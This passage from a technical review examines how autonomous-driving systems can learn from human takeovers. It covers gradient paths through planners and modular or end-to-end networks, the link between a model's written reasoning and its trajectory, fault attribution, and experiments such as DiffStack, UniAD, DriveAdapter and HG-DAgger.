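The car keeps its speed, and the human brakes. With m = 0.5, the loss is 1.1, and its gradient is −0.2 with respect to the collision weight and +1 with respect to the effort weight. A step of 0.7 changes the weights to 2.14 and 0.30. The penalty is now 0.30 for braking and 0.43 for keeping speed, so the car brakes. But the update mostly lowered the effort weight. The old planner braked when the collision term exceeded 0.5, and the new one brakes when it exceeds 0.14. If the true gap of 15 metres corresponds to a collision term of 0.8, the old weights would have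 made the car brake at that value.

If the collision term is differentiable, the loss also pushes it upwards, and the gradient can continue from there into prediction or perception. Some designs lack that link. Chen and colleagues note that NMP, a well-known planner, learns a cost map alongside object detection without linking the costs directly to the detections. Correcting the costs therefore may not make the detections more accurate.

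Learning the cost from a correction also requires suitable candidate trajectories and cost terms. If the human swerved onto the hard shoulder and every candidate stays in its lane, no weights can make the planner copy the swerve. If the human slowed for a reason that no term describes, training can only adjust the weights on other terms. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) starts from the difficulty of specifying and tuning a cost by hand, and learns the cost together with the predictions.

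### Differentiating through an optimiser

Some planners refine a trajectory repeatedly until it stops improving. Back-propagating through every repetition takes memory and time, but implicit differentiation needs only the final trajectory. The slope of the cost is zero at the best trajectory, so the method calculates how that trajectory must change to keep the slope at zero when an input changes.

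A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle needs a constant deceleration of r = 10²/(2d) to stop within a distance d, which is 2 m/s² for the reported 25 metres. Suppose the planner picks the deceleration a that minimises (a − r)² + a², where the second term stands for comfort. The slope is 2(a − r) + 2a, which is zero at a = r/2 = 1. If r rises slightly, a must rise half as much to keep the slope at zero. Near 25 metres, r rises by 0.08 for each metre taken off the gap, so the chosen deceleration rises by 0.04. This rate links the human's braking to the gap estimate, and calculating it doesn't require retracing the optimiser's steps.

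Real controllers also have limits, such as the maximum steering angle. Karkus and colleagues apply implicit differentiation to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend "the slope is zero" to problems with limits. When a solution sits firmly against a limit, a small change in the input does not move it, so no gradient passes through it. If the optimiser fails to converge, their program passes no gradient for that example. This could remove some of the most important scenes from training, because a planner may be more likely to fail in the situations where a human takes over.

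The gradient in this system reaches the cost weights and the prediction network but no further, because the positions of other vehicles come from outside the system. The prediction network could compensate for a gap that is 10 metres too long only by predicting that the vehicle ahead will end up 10 metres nearer than it should. Karkus and colleagues report that their system learned to compensate for errors they introduced between modules. That may improve the driving, but it hides the original error. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) sends gradients to the initial plan, the cost weights and the predicted paths of other road users.

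### A modular network trained as one

In this design, the human's braking can change the planning head, then the internal features it takes as input, and finally the layers that process the camera images.

Ordinary training also supplies labels for objects, lanes and other vehicles' movements, which keep the intermediate outputs close to the truth. A takeover log from a customer's car is unlikely to include such labels. Without them, the braking error is the only training signal, and the correction is split among the parts of the system as arbitrarily as before. The intermediate outputs may not show what changed, because the planning head uses features instead of finished boxes. Training can alter the features that affect braking while the displayed box still puts the vehicle 25 metres away.

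Developers often freeze parts of the network so that a correction cannot change them, though a gradient can still pass through a frozen layer to earlier ones. Ren and colleagues trained only the planning parts, and also used a hard selection in their planning loss. Only the candidate trajectory closest to the target has its shape corrected, and the component that scores the candidates learns to rank that trajectory higher. If the car chose "continue" and another candidate already brakes, training improves the braking trajectory and ranks it higher. The shape of "continue" is left unchanged, which preserves a manoeuvre that may be right elsewhere.

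Freezing the perception layers limits what the planning head can learn from a correction. If the frozen features are identical for a gap of 15 metres and a gap of 25, the planning head must produce the same braking in both. If half of such scenes need full braking and half need none, its best output under a squared-error loss is 0.5, or half braking, every time. More takeovers would not help until someone retrained the perception layers.

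There can be good reasons to freeze the image layers. Chen and colleagues describe two reinforcement-learning systems that first trained their image layers on labelled tasks, then froze them and trained only a shallow policy head. They think gradients from reinforcement learning may be too weak to train deep perception networks.

### A single network

A single network has no hand-written rule or detection cut-off to block a correction's gradient. If every layer is trainable, the human's braking can change any of them. However, the gradient can reach every layer and still contain almost no useful information.

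Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed this with a task in which each example consists of several small images, each containing a line that slopes up or down. The correct output depends on whether the number of downward slopes is odd or even. One network judges each slope and a second combines the answers. The researchers trained the two networks together, once on the final answer alone and once with extra labels for the individual slopes. With more images per example, training on the final answer alone no longer made progress within 20,000 steps, whereas training with the extra labels needed only 2,500.

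In this task, the final answer flips whenever any one slope changes, so an error gives almost no clue about which image the first network misjudged. For a related task, the part of the gradient that depends on the correct rule provably shrinks in proportion to the number of possible rules, which doubles with every extra input. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports a similar breakdown in networks built by stacking modules on top of a working digit recogniser. With three extra modules, only one run in ten succeeded, and with four, the weights hardly moved from their starting values.

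These experiments show that a network can need labels on its intermediate steps even when nothing blocks the gradient. They are old, though, and do not imply that a modern driving network will fail to learn from takeovers. Driving is also much easier to learn than the tasks they used, because braking usually varies smoothly with distance, and corrections normally adjust a network that already drives and so has most of the useful features.

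### Language as a layer that people can label

In a vision-language-action model, a person or program can attach a corrected description to the scene, such as "the vehicle ahead is 15 metres away, so brake". Words are easier to correct than internal features. *Learning from Mistakes* relies on corrected descriptions for the moments before a takeover. But they help only if the words, or the training on them, influence the trajectory.

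The written reasoning's influence on the trajectory depends on how the designers connect the two. In AutoVLA, the model writes its reasoning and then generates the trajectory from a context that includes that text. ORION passes its planner an internal planning signal instead of the written words. OmniDrive's planning head does not take the reasoning as input. An error in the trajectory cannot flow back through the written words, because choosing a word is a discrete choice, but it can flow back through features that the words and the trajectory share.

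In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four models and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase and blanked the cameras for comparison. Two of the models behaved very differently on the same real driving events.

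| Test | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement when they deleted the text | 0.67 m | 0.005 m |
| Average movement when they rewrote the decision | 0.26 m | 0.64 m |
| Average movement when they blanked the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.28 m |
| Path ended on the side named in the text | 66 of 74 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's unedited text usually matches its path, including in 187 of 202 scenes from a second dataset. But removing the text changes the path more than altering its meaning does. Agreement between text and path is therefore poor evidence that the text controls the path, since both may come from the same features. Alpamayo-1.5 is more sensitive to meaning, yet its stated direction predicts its path no better than chance. The direction test may somewhat understate this agreement, because a path nudged to the right on a left-hand bend could still end on the left.

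Other work also finds a weak connection between models' reasoning in language and their planning. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route caused large drops. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation across models between accuracy on cause-and-effect questions and trajectory accuracy. It tested 13 models, three of them not built for driving, so it could have missed a moderate correlation.

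None of these studies trained a model on takeovers. Training on corrected descriptions can change shared features and so improve the driving indirectly, even where the trajectory does not depend on the finished description. Still, a developer who corrects only the descriptions has little reason to expect the car to brake. It seems much safer to correct the trajectory as well, and then edit the description to see whether the trajectory changes.

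### Finding the part at fault

When several parts of a system are imperfect, an error may not be the fault of just one of them. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied this in a system that writes captions for photographs. One component lists the objects and activities it detects, a second turns the list into possible captions, and a third picks the best caption. One caption described a blender sitting on a cake. The first component had wrongly listed a blender, though with low confidence, the second had written an implausible sentence, and the third had picked it.

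The method tests repairs before anyone builds them. People correct one component's output by hand, the system runs again from that point, and other people judge the new caption. Over 1,000 images, correcting the detector improved the results by 18%, correcting the caption writer by 3%, and correcting the component that makes the final choice by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the final choice. In some cases a correct repair made the caption worse because later components had adapted to the earlier fault. In the same way, a 30-metre threshold causes harsher braking after a perception repair.

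An engineer can do the same with a takeover log by replacing the reported 25 metres with 15 and running the planner again. Braking rises to 0.73, but raising the threshold from 20 to 30 gives exactly the same result. Either change would have fixed the braking in this scene, and the measured gap shows which one is correct. Without a measurement, the engineer can try both changes on many other scenes, where the higher threshold would probably cause needless braking. Replaying the log this way works only if the modules exchange something a person can read and replace, because a block of internal features is hard to correct by hand.

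Statistics from many failures offer an easier first guess at which component is at fault. *SETA* (2026) warns against blaming the first component that visibly fails, since an earlier one may have passed on an error too subtle for its checks to catch. It measures how strongly each component's failures are associated with failures of the whole system, and scales the results to add up to one. Its example is a railway system with one module for finding the track and another for obstacles. A team can use these weights to decide where to look, but a module may fail often in difficult scenes without causing the takeovers there.

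### What a gradient path cannot supply

Some corrections depend on information that does not reach the model's later layers. A driver may brake because of a siren or because a pedestrian made eye contact. If the sensors did not record the cue, or an early layer discarded it, the later layers cannot learn to respond to it. Training will instead associate the braking with something else in the scene, perhaps a parked van, and so add to the causal confusion that corrections should reduce. A complete gradient path can make this worse because it lets training adjust more parameters to fit the false association.

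A correction can also damage behaviour that was already good. Suppose g₁ is the gradient of the loss for the takeover scene and g₂ is the gradient for another scene. After a small gradient step of size η on the first scene, the loss on the second changes by about −η(g₁ · g₂), so it falls if the gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite directions. With a single braking threshold, for example, the scenes conflict when one needs a higher threshold and the other a lower one. A large network can more easily treat the scenes differently, but training does not optimise for this unless the data include the second scene or something like it.

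Ren and colleagues warn of this risk, noting that copying takeovers directly can conflict with abilities the model has acquired. Chembu and colleagues give a rough indication of its size. They compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from, and the driving versions scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower on questions about causes in traffic scenes. These are losses in answering questions after extensive retraining, so they do not measure how much driving skill a batch of takeovers would erase. The wide range suggests that the training method matters, and Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences to the design of the later training, not to the size of the models.

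### Corrections without a gradient path

When the gradient path is broken, the system can still learn from a correction if people apply it by hand. In the braking example, an annotator changes the gap label to 15 metres, and the perception module trains on the new label with gradients that never pass through the brake. An engineer can also refit the planner's cost function using the human's trajectory, or add a rule such as a minimum distance to vulnerable road users.

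Automatic corrections are also possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that for some simple networks with flat regions, where the gradient is zero, a different update rule can still find the solution. For a hard threshold that triggers braking, such a rule could raise the threshold by a small fixed amount whenever the human brakes and the car does not, and lower it in the opposite case. This rule works without a gradient, but it assumes that the threshold caused the disagreement.

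Manual work is slower but may still be practical. At an illustrative ten minutes each, diagnosing Ren and colleagues' 11,162 takeovers would take about 1,860 hours, roughly one person's working year, though difficult cases would take longer. A larger problem is that the annotator has to know why the human intervened, and the log seldom includes the reason.

### Separate modules or one network

Supporters of separate modules argue that engineers can find and contain a fault. They can compare the reported gap with the true one, substitute the true value in a replay, and retrain one module without changing the others. They can also keep independent checks, such as a rule that rejects any path through a detected object. The best reply is that this works only for faults that show up in the data passed between modules. A box around a sanitation worker may not show that he is looking away and about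 to step back. Chen and colleagues note that such human-defined summaries can lose useful information, and no correction to the planner can recover it.

Supporters of a single network argue that it need not discard any information in advance. If the worker's posture predicts his next step, repeated corrections can teach the network to use posture, even if no engineer thought to include it. But the network may instead learn to slow for orange clothing, and tests of the final trajectory may not reveal this until the car encounters a traffic cone. Developers can still add a safety check after the network, but the check needs its own representation of the scene to judge the path.

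A network can also keep readable intermediate outputs and pass gradients through all of them. This seems the best arrangement for learning from takeovers, provided developers add true labels for some of the intermediate outputs in the takeover scenes. The gradient then supplies detail that engineers did not anticipate, and the labels limit how far one part can distort its output to compensate for another. Without the labels, joint training mainly lets errors spread across more parts, which makes them harder to find.

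| Design | Does the signal arrive? | Can engineers locate the fault? | What else may change? | Who must do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned perception, hand-written planner | It stops at the rules unless someone makes them differentiable | Usually, by checking and replacing module outputs | Little at first, but later modules may depend on the old error | Annotators and planning engineers |
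| Planner with a learned cost | It reaches the weights through a margin or probability loss, and earlier parts only if the cost terms are differentiable | Partly: the changed weight is visible, but its cause may lie in perception | Every scene that uses the same weights | Engineers who choose the cost terms and candidate paths |
| Modular network trained as one | It reaches every part that is not frozen | Partly, if the intermediate outputs have true labels | Shared features, and so detection and prediction too | The training team, with annotators for intermediate labels |
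| Single network | It reaches every trainable layer, though sometimes with little information | Rarely, except through many test scenes | Potentially any driving behaviour | The training team, with extensive testing afterwards |
| Vision-language-action model | It reaches the trajectory part and shared features; the words need labels of their own | The text offers a clue that may not match the real cause | Driving and language ability | People or programs that write descriptions, and testers who check their effect on the path |

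## Experiments on systems trained through their planner

The clearest way to measure what a gradient path contributes is to train the same system twice, once with the path open and once with it blocked. Few studies do this. Most add or remove whole tasks, or change the design along with the path, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the path.

### Prediction trained through a planner

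DiffStack, by Karkus and colleagues, comes closest to a clean comparison. It has a learned prediction network, a planner with a five-term cost, and a controller that smooths the chosen trajectory. The standard version had the same modules but trained the network only on prediction errors, while DiffStack also trained it on errors in the plan and the final trajectory. The data came from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, with four seconds of history and three seconds of future in each example.

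The main measure is the "hindsight cost", which applies the planner's cost function to the final trajectory using the other vehicles' real movements. The table gives this cost in hundredths, relative to a planner that ignores the nearest vehicle, and lower is better. The result for each trained version is an average over five training runs.

| What trained the prediction network | Position error | Hindsight cost |
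|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | 1.32 m | −1.61 |
| Prediction errors, with more weight on nearby vehicles | 1.34 m | −1.68 |
| Prediction errors, with more weight where the cost is sensitive to them | 1.43 m | −1.77 |
| Planning and control errors only | 1.37 m | −1.87 |
| All three kinds of error (DiffStack) | 1.27 m | −1.86 |
| No network: the true future replaces the prediction | 0 m | −2.25 |

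Training through the planner closed about 39% of the gap between the standard version and perfect predictions, a difference several times the standard error. However, weighting prediction errors by their effect on the cost achieved almost two-thirds of that gain without sending any error back through the planner. The measure also favours DiffStack, because DiffStack was trained on the same cost that the test computes.

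Without the prediction loss, the plans were just as good and the predicted positions only slightly worse, but the network's probabilities fitted the data badly. Karkus and colleagues explain that the control cost does not depend on how spread out the predictions are, so nothing in training kept the spread accurate. Training on takeovers alone could similarly degrade outputs that the planner doesn't use but another module needs.

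In another experiment, Karkus and colleagues deliberately shifted all the prediction targets by one metre. The standard version then planned worse than if it had ignored the other vehicle, with a cost of +3.13. DiffStack, trained on the same faulty targets, reached −1.61, the same as the standard version with correct targets. Its position error fell from 3.64 to 2.01 metres, so the planning signal moved the predictions closer to the truth, but the error was still well above the 1.27 metres achieved with correct targets.

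DiffStack also did better in ten-second closed-loop simulations, in which the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Its cost was −4.37, against +0.87 for the standard version. The collision part of the cost was nearly identical (−8.20 and −8.21), and the whole gain came from staying in lane and using gentler controls. The standard version often wrongly predicted that a vehicle would intrude into the lane, and the planner swerved to avoid it.

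The version closest to learning from a human correction was trained on the distance between the planned path and the path the human drove. Its squared error fell by 0.024 square metres, a small gain in absolute terms. Karkus and colleagues suspect that their five-term cost cannot fully capture human driving, and that ordinary driving contains few close interactions to learn from. Takeovers might help with the shortage of interactions but not with the limits of the cost. Letting training adjust the cost weights as well reduced the squared error from 0.38 to 0.32 square metres. Training lowered the weight on control effort and raised the weights on lane keeping and reaching the goal. Karkus and colleagues held the collision weight fixed for safety, so this experiment could not have corrected a planner that was too aggressive around other vehicles.

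### A learned cost for every position

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo et al., 2021) also uses planning errors to train the layers that process sensor data. Its network takes LiDAR readings and a detailed map. One branch detects vehicles and forecasts their movements, and another produces a cost volume, a grid that assigns a cost to every position at each of several future moments. The planner samples many drivable trajectories, adds up the costs along each, and selects the one with the lowest total. A margin loss trains the network to assign the human's trajectory a lower cost than randomly sampled ones.

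The dataset had 6,500 recorded scenarios from North American cities, with 1,000 kept for testing. The tests were open-loop and counted a collision when the planned path overlapped another vehicle's position within three seconds. In some versions, the planning loss included a penalty that required trajectories to score worse by a fixed amount if they broke a traffic rule or hit something.

| Training | Detection accuracy | Collisions | Solid yellow line crossed |
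|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and forecasting only | 81.3 | – | – |
| Planning only, no penalty | – | 1.42% | 3.85% |
| Both, no penalty | 81.1 | 1.40% | 3.26% |
| Both, with penalty | 81.1 | 0.78% | 2.99% |

Nearly all of the fall in collisions between the planning-only version and the full model came from the penalty, a hand-written rule applied during training. When neither version used the penalty, adding detection labels reduced line crossings but barely changed the collision rate. Zeng and colleagues conclude that detection labels improve planning, but they compare the full model with a planning-only version that lacked both the labels and the penalty. The results show that planning errors can train shared layers without noticeably harming detection, at least when detection labels are also used in training.

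A planner with the same trajectory sampler but a hand-written cost had a collision rate of 2.21%. That cost was crude, with one value for the road ahead, one for objects and one for everything else, so a well-tuned cost might have performed closer to the learned one.

Later designs changed the cost or how it is learned. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) uses the predicted occupancy of the road directly as a planning cost. The earlier planner lacked this link between perception and cost, which means that correcting the cost also corrects the prediction. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) learns a cost map from cameras alone and replaces the margin loss with a probability loss over about 1,000 template trajectories.

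### UniAD and its tasks

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, which connects five parts, one each for tracking vehicles, mapping the road, forecasting each vehicle's motion, forecasting which areas will be occupied, and planning. Training covers only tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then all five parts for another 20.

Hu and colleagues trained versions with different combinations of parts on nuScenes and tested them in open loop:

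| Parts trained with the planner | Distance from the human's path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| The same four, as separate outputs that do not feed the planner | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

The last row suggests that the extra tasks help only if the planner can use their results. But no version keeps all the connections and blocks only the planner's gradient, so the experiment cannot show whether training on planning errors improved the earlier parts. The planner may instead have benefited from better features that training on perception labels alone could have produced.

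Some of the fall in collisions may not come from learning. A separate optimiser, used when the car drives but not in training, pushes the planned path away from areas that UniAD predicts will be occupied. In another comparison, adding this optimiser cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05% but moved the path slightly further from the human's. Of the first three versions in the table, only the third has the occupancy forecasts that the optimiser needs.

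Other researchers have questioned whether all these labelled tasks are necessary. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that a model that needs no hand-labelled 3D boxes had a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with 0.71% for UniAD. Such a model would suit takeover logs, which seldom have these labels, but this comparison was also open-loop. UniAD's original tests included no closed-loop driving, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out, and its later scores on Bench2Drive were poor.

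An experiment on UniAD shows that the design of the planning head can determine whether a training signal helps. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaced UniAD's way of learning speed with one that scores candidate speeds on several criteria. With the original head, the driving score on a small CARLA test fell from 45.12 to 40.50. With a new head and the same training objective, it rose to 59.44. The original head compresses the scene into a single vector, while the new one has a separate vector for each criterion. Small CARLA tests are noisy, but the 19-point difference between the two heads is large. If a model fails to improve after training on takeovers, the cause may therefore be its planning head rather than the takeovers.

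### What joint training does to perception

Planning errors that reach perception can also make it worse. UniAD showed little sign of this. Its tracking score rose from 0.348 when tracking was trained alone to 0.358 in the full system, and its lane-mapping score fell from 0.305 to 0.302. However, *Divide and Merge* (2025) reports that end-to-end training typically harms the detection of objects and road features, because the same part of the network learns what things are and how they move. Learning the two separately removed the harm, and related tasks such as detection and mapping could still help each other.

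*UniLION* (2025) found that joint training matched or beat training on single tasks. The comparison covered perception tasks such as detection, tracking and map segmentation, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a planning error. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) provides a more direct test. It divides the losses of an existing driving model, HiP-AD, into a perception group and a planning group and trains different parameters for each. It reports better open-loop and closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, which suggests that the two groups had been interfering with each other. Like freezing perception, this division would keep both justified and misdirected corrections from takeovers out of perception.

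The evidence that combining perception and planning improves the plan is more consistent, although it rarely isolates the effect of the gradient. With the same type of planner, *UniTeD* (2026) scored 2.8 points higher with a unified network than with separate perception and planning, on a measure that combines safety, progress and comfort. Its best version scored 90.2. *HiP-AD* (2025) reports that running perception and planning side by side, with repeated exchanges between them, clearly beat running perception first. Both comparisons change the information the planner receives as well as what can train perception.

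Joint training can also help when the model produces language. *DriveRX* (2025) compared two versions of the same vision-language model, one trained by reinforcement learning on four driving tasks together and one trained on each task separately. Joint training raised the perception score from 24.73 to 32.88 and the planning score from 76.11 to 78.63. Another language model graded the answers, and neither version drove a car.

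Many developers avoid the question by keeping perception separate. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes several recent systems that train perception on its own large datasets and then train only prediction and planning together. It gives two reasons: planning data are scarcer, and joint training benefits prediction and planning more. Separate perception also avoids a problem described in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). When a unified model drives well, it may be unclear which part is responsible, because the model may be relying on the car's speed or route and making little use of the cameras.

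### A frozen planner with adapters

*DriveAdapter* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) instead kept the planner fixed and trained the rest of the system to work with it. The planner, Roach, had learned by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator, which gave it a perfect overhead map of vehicles, lanes and traffic lights. Because Roach did not learn by copying recordings, Jia and colleagues expected it to avoid the causal confusion that affects cloned planners, such as waiting for neighbouring cars to move instead of for the light to change.

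Roach drove badly when it was first connected to a perception network. On long CARLA routes, its driving score was 74.2 with the perfect map but fell to 8.9 when a network using four cameras and a LiDAR produced the map. TransFuser, an ordinary cloned network, scored 31.0 on the same routes. The perception network was strong for its time, but its maps were blurred and incomplete and sometimes showed the wrong traffic light, and Roach had never trained on such maps. So good perception and a good planner do not necessarily make a good driver, and it would be hard to say which of the two a takeover should correct.

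Jia and colleagues solved this by inserting adapters, small trainable networks, between the layers of the frozen planner. Each adapter receives the previous layer's output and features from the sensors, and is trained to reproduce the internal features the planner would have had with a perfect map. With the adapters, they report the best results at the time on two closed-loop CARLA benchmarks.

Roach also makes mistakes with perfect input, and adding hand-written rules, such as one for emergency braking, raised its score from 74.2 to 87.0. When a rule overrides the planner, DriveAdapter stops training the adapters to imitate Roach's features and instead sends the error in the final action back through the frozen planner to all the adapters. The rule acts much like a human who takes over. But at these moments the planner was wrong even with a perfect map, and it is the one part that cannot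 change, so the adapters must learn to give it altered features that happen to produce the right action. This may improve the driving, but it makes the adapters depend on the planner's existing mistakes.

### Rules against learned planners

DriveAdapter's results raise the question of how planners compare when they all receive perfect input. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tests this in 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and covers progress, safety margins, speed limits and comfort. A collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score to zero.

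The simplest planner was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following the vehicle ahead. It sets the acceleration to a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²), where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the desired safe gap. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ by hand. The car accelerates at nearly a on an empty road and eases off as its speed approaches v₀ or the gap shrinks towards s\*.

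Dauner and colleagues extended this into a planner called PDM-Closed. It creates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and chooses the one with the best score. It assumes other vehicles will keep their current speed and direction, and brakes hard if it predicts a collision within two seconds.

| Planner | Type | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
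|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 86 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |

The open-loop ranking is almost the reverse of the closed-loop one. PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score, is a small network whose only inputs are the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, so it has no information about other vehicles. Dauner and colleagues combined the two approaches by letting a learned network adjust the rule-based plan. The closed-loop score stayed at 92 when the network could change only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller never uses, but fell to 58 when it could change the whole plan.

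This is strong evidence against cloned planners of that period, but the test favored the rule-based planner. Every planner had a detailed map and the exact positions of other vehicles. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, and it scores candidates much as the benchmark does. A replay of the human's recorded driving scored only 80 in the same test, so a score of 92 does not mean better driving than a human's.

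A preliminary version of the combined planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, and all the leading entries added rule-based processing to a learned forecast. Learned driving has improved greatly since then, as shown by the gap between UniAD and SparseDriveV2 on Bench2Drive. Those models drive from sensor data in a different simulator, so their scores do not show whether they would beat PDM-Closed, and the 2023 ranking may not hold for current planners. PDM-Closed could not learn from a takeover, because it has no learned parameters.

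### Human feedback above an optimiser

Most of the learned systems above trained on recordings of ordinary driving or on a scripted or simulated expert. Their results show that training can use an error in the plan to change an earlier part of the system, but not that learning from a takeover would correct the part at fault. DiffStack's experiment with shifted targets comes closest to testing this, because the researchers knew where the fault was. Linking perception and planning more closely does not remove the weaknesses of imitation. *Perception in Plan* (2025), which uses the planned path to guide what the network looks for in the scene, beat earlier methods on Bench2Drive but still had a relatively low success rate. The paper describes this as a common problem of models trained by imitation and proposes adding reinforcement learning.

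*Visually-guided motion planning for autonomous driving from interactive demonstrations* (Pérez-Dattari, Brito and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from Delft University of Technology that did learn from human interventions. The system divides the driving between a network and an optimiser. The network sets a target speed based on the image from the front camera. The optimiser, a model predictive controller, repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead that follows the route at about that speed while avoiding obstacles and staying within the car's physical limits.

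A person watches the car drive in CARLA and intervenes when its behaviour seems wrong. The intervention replaces only the network's target speed, while the optimiser continues to steer and avoid obstacles. The system stores the images and the human's speeds from each intervention. Training then minimises the average of −ln π(u|s), where π(u|s) is the probability the network assigns to the human's speed u in situation s. Because the correction applies directly to the network's output, training needs no gradient from the optimiser.

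This arrangement limits the harm a poor correction can do. If the person asks for too high a speed, the optimiser still has to keep the car clear of the obstacles it knows about. But a correction can still change the wrong part of the system. Suppose the car brakes late because the optimiser has the wrong position for a parked van. If the person lowers the target speed, the network learns to drive slowly in similar scenes, but the optimiser's error remains. The network also cannot learn to steer differently, and Pérez-Dattari and colleagues acknowledge that speed alone cannot reproduce human driving exactly.

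In simulation, they report fewer collisions than earlier planners based on optimisation alone and better use of data than those based on learning alone. To use the method with takeovers on the road, a developer would have to convert the driver's pedal use into a target speed and find another use for the steering, which may be the most important part of the correction in an evasive manoeuvre.

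## Experiments with people taking over in simulators and on test vehicles

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues let the human correct only the target speed. In most other experiments of this kind, a person takes full control of a car or robot while its policy is still learning, and the policy retrains on the result soon afterwards. The methods differ mainly in how they interpret the takeover. It can count as a demonstration, a judgment on the preceding driving, a late reaction, a decision that took the human some effort, or a replacement for the reward in reinforcement learning.

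### Takeovers as demonstrations

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) designed HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) to avoid the poor steering that people give DAgger when they lack full control of the car. The human decides when to take over and when to hand back, and has uninterrupted control in between. The policy trains only on these takeovers and an initial set of demonstrations. It minimises the usual behaviour-cloning loss, the average of ℓ(π(s), a_h), where a_h is the human's action in situation s. The loss excludes the software's own driving, including the mistake that caused the takeover.

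The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The policy received seven numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle in each lane, and chose a steering angle and a speed. Kelly and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 recorded human actions. They then ran five rounds of DAgger, HG-DAgger or further cloning, adding about 2,000 human actions per round. In simulation, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the human had control for less of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the steering then felt delayed to the human, which made the recorded actions worse.

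Kelly and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real car with simulated obstacles. One person drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals while a safety driver monitored the car. In the first 5,000 samples of test driving, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and HG-DAgger had none of either. The published rates imply that the cloned policy and DAgger each drove about a kilometre. A policy that collided once per kilometre on average would still complete a kilometre without a collision about 37% of the time, so HG-DAgger's lack of collisions is weak evidence. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further tests.

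HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to estimate where the policy is unsafe. The policy consists of several neural networks, and its "doubt" in a situation measures how much their outputs differ. The program records the doubt at every takeover. The safety threshold τ is the average of the last quarter of these values, because the latest takeovers come from policies most like the final one.

To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started simulated drives from similar positions near obstacles, with doubt either below or above τ. Above the threshold, the collision rate was 12 times as high (7.5 against 0.6 per kilometre) and the road departure rate 20 times as high, so the threshold separated risky positions from safer ones in this task. But low doubt does not guarantee safe driving, because networks trained on the same data can produce the same wrong action. Kelly and colleagues proposed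 using the threshold to hand control to a more cautious controller, but left this to future work.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) tested HG-DAgger on a harder task in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. They used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new road layouts and adds traffic, cones and other obstacles. HG-DAgger's policy reached the destination in 4% of test drives, compared with 64% for Intervention Weighted Regression, a similar method that gives takeovers more weight in training. Li and colleagues ran each method only once, but the large gap suggests that a few important takeovers can have little effect when a much larger set of ordinary driving dominates the loss.

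### Takeovers as judgements on the driving before them

A policy trained only on recoveries can learn to recover well without learning to avoid the situations it recovers from. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues addressed this in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) with Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also learns from the software's driving. They extended the work in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021).

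EIL learns a score Q(s, a) for each action, where lower is better, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. A fixed number B separates acceptable scores from bad ones. Each part of the log puts a different constraint on the score:

- Uneventful automated driving should score at or below B, since the human let it continue.
- The software's last actions before a takeover should score above B.
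- During the takeover, the human's action should score lower than every alternative a′.

The loss adds up the violations:

L = Σ_good max(0, Q − B) + Σ_bad max(0, B − Q) + λ Σ_human Σ_a′ max(0, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a′)).

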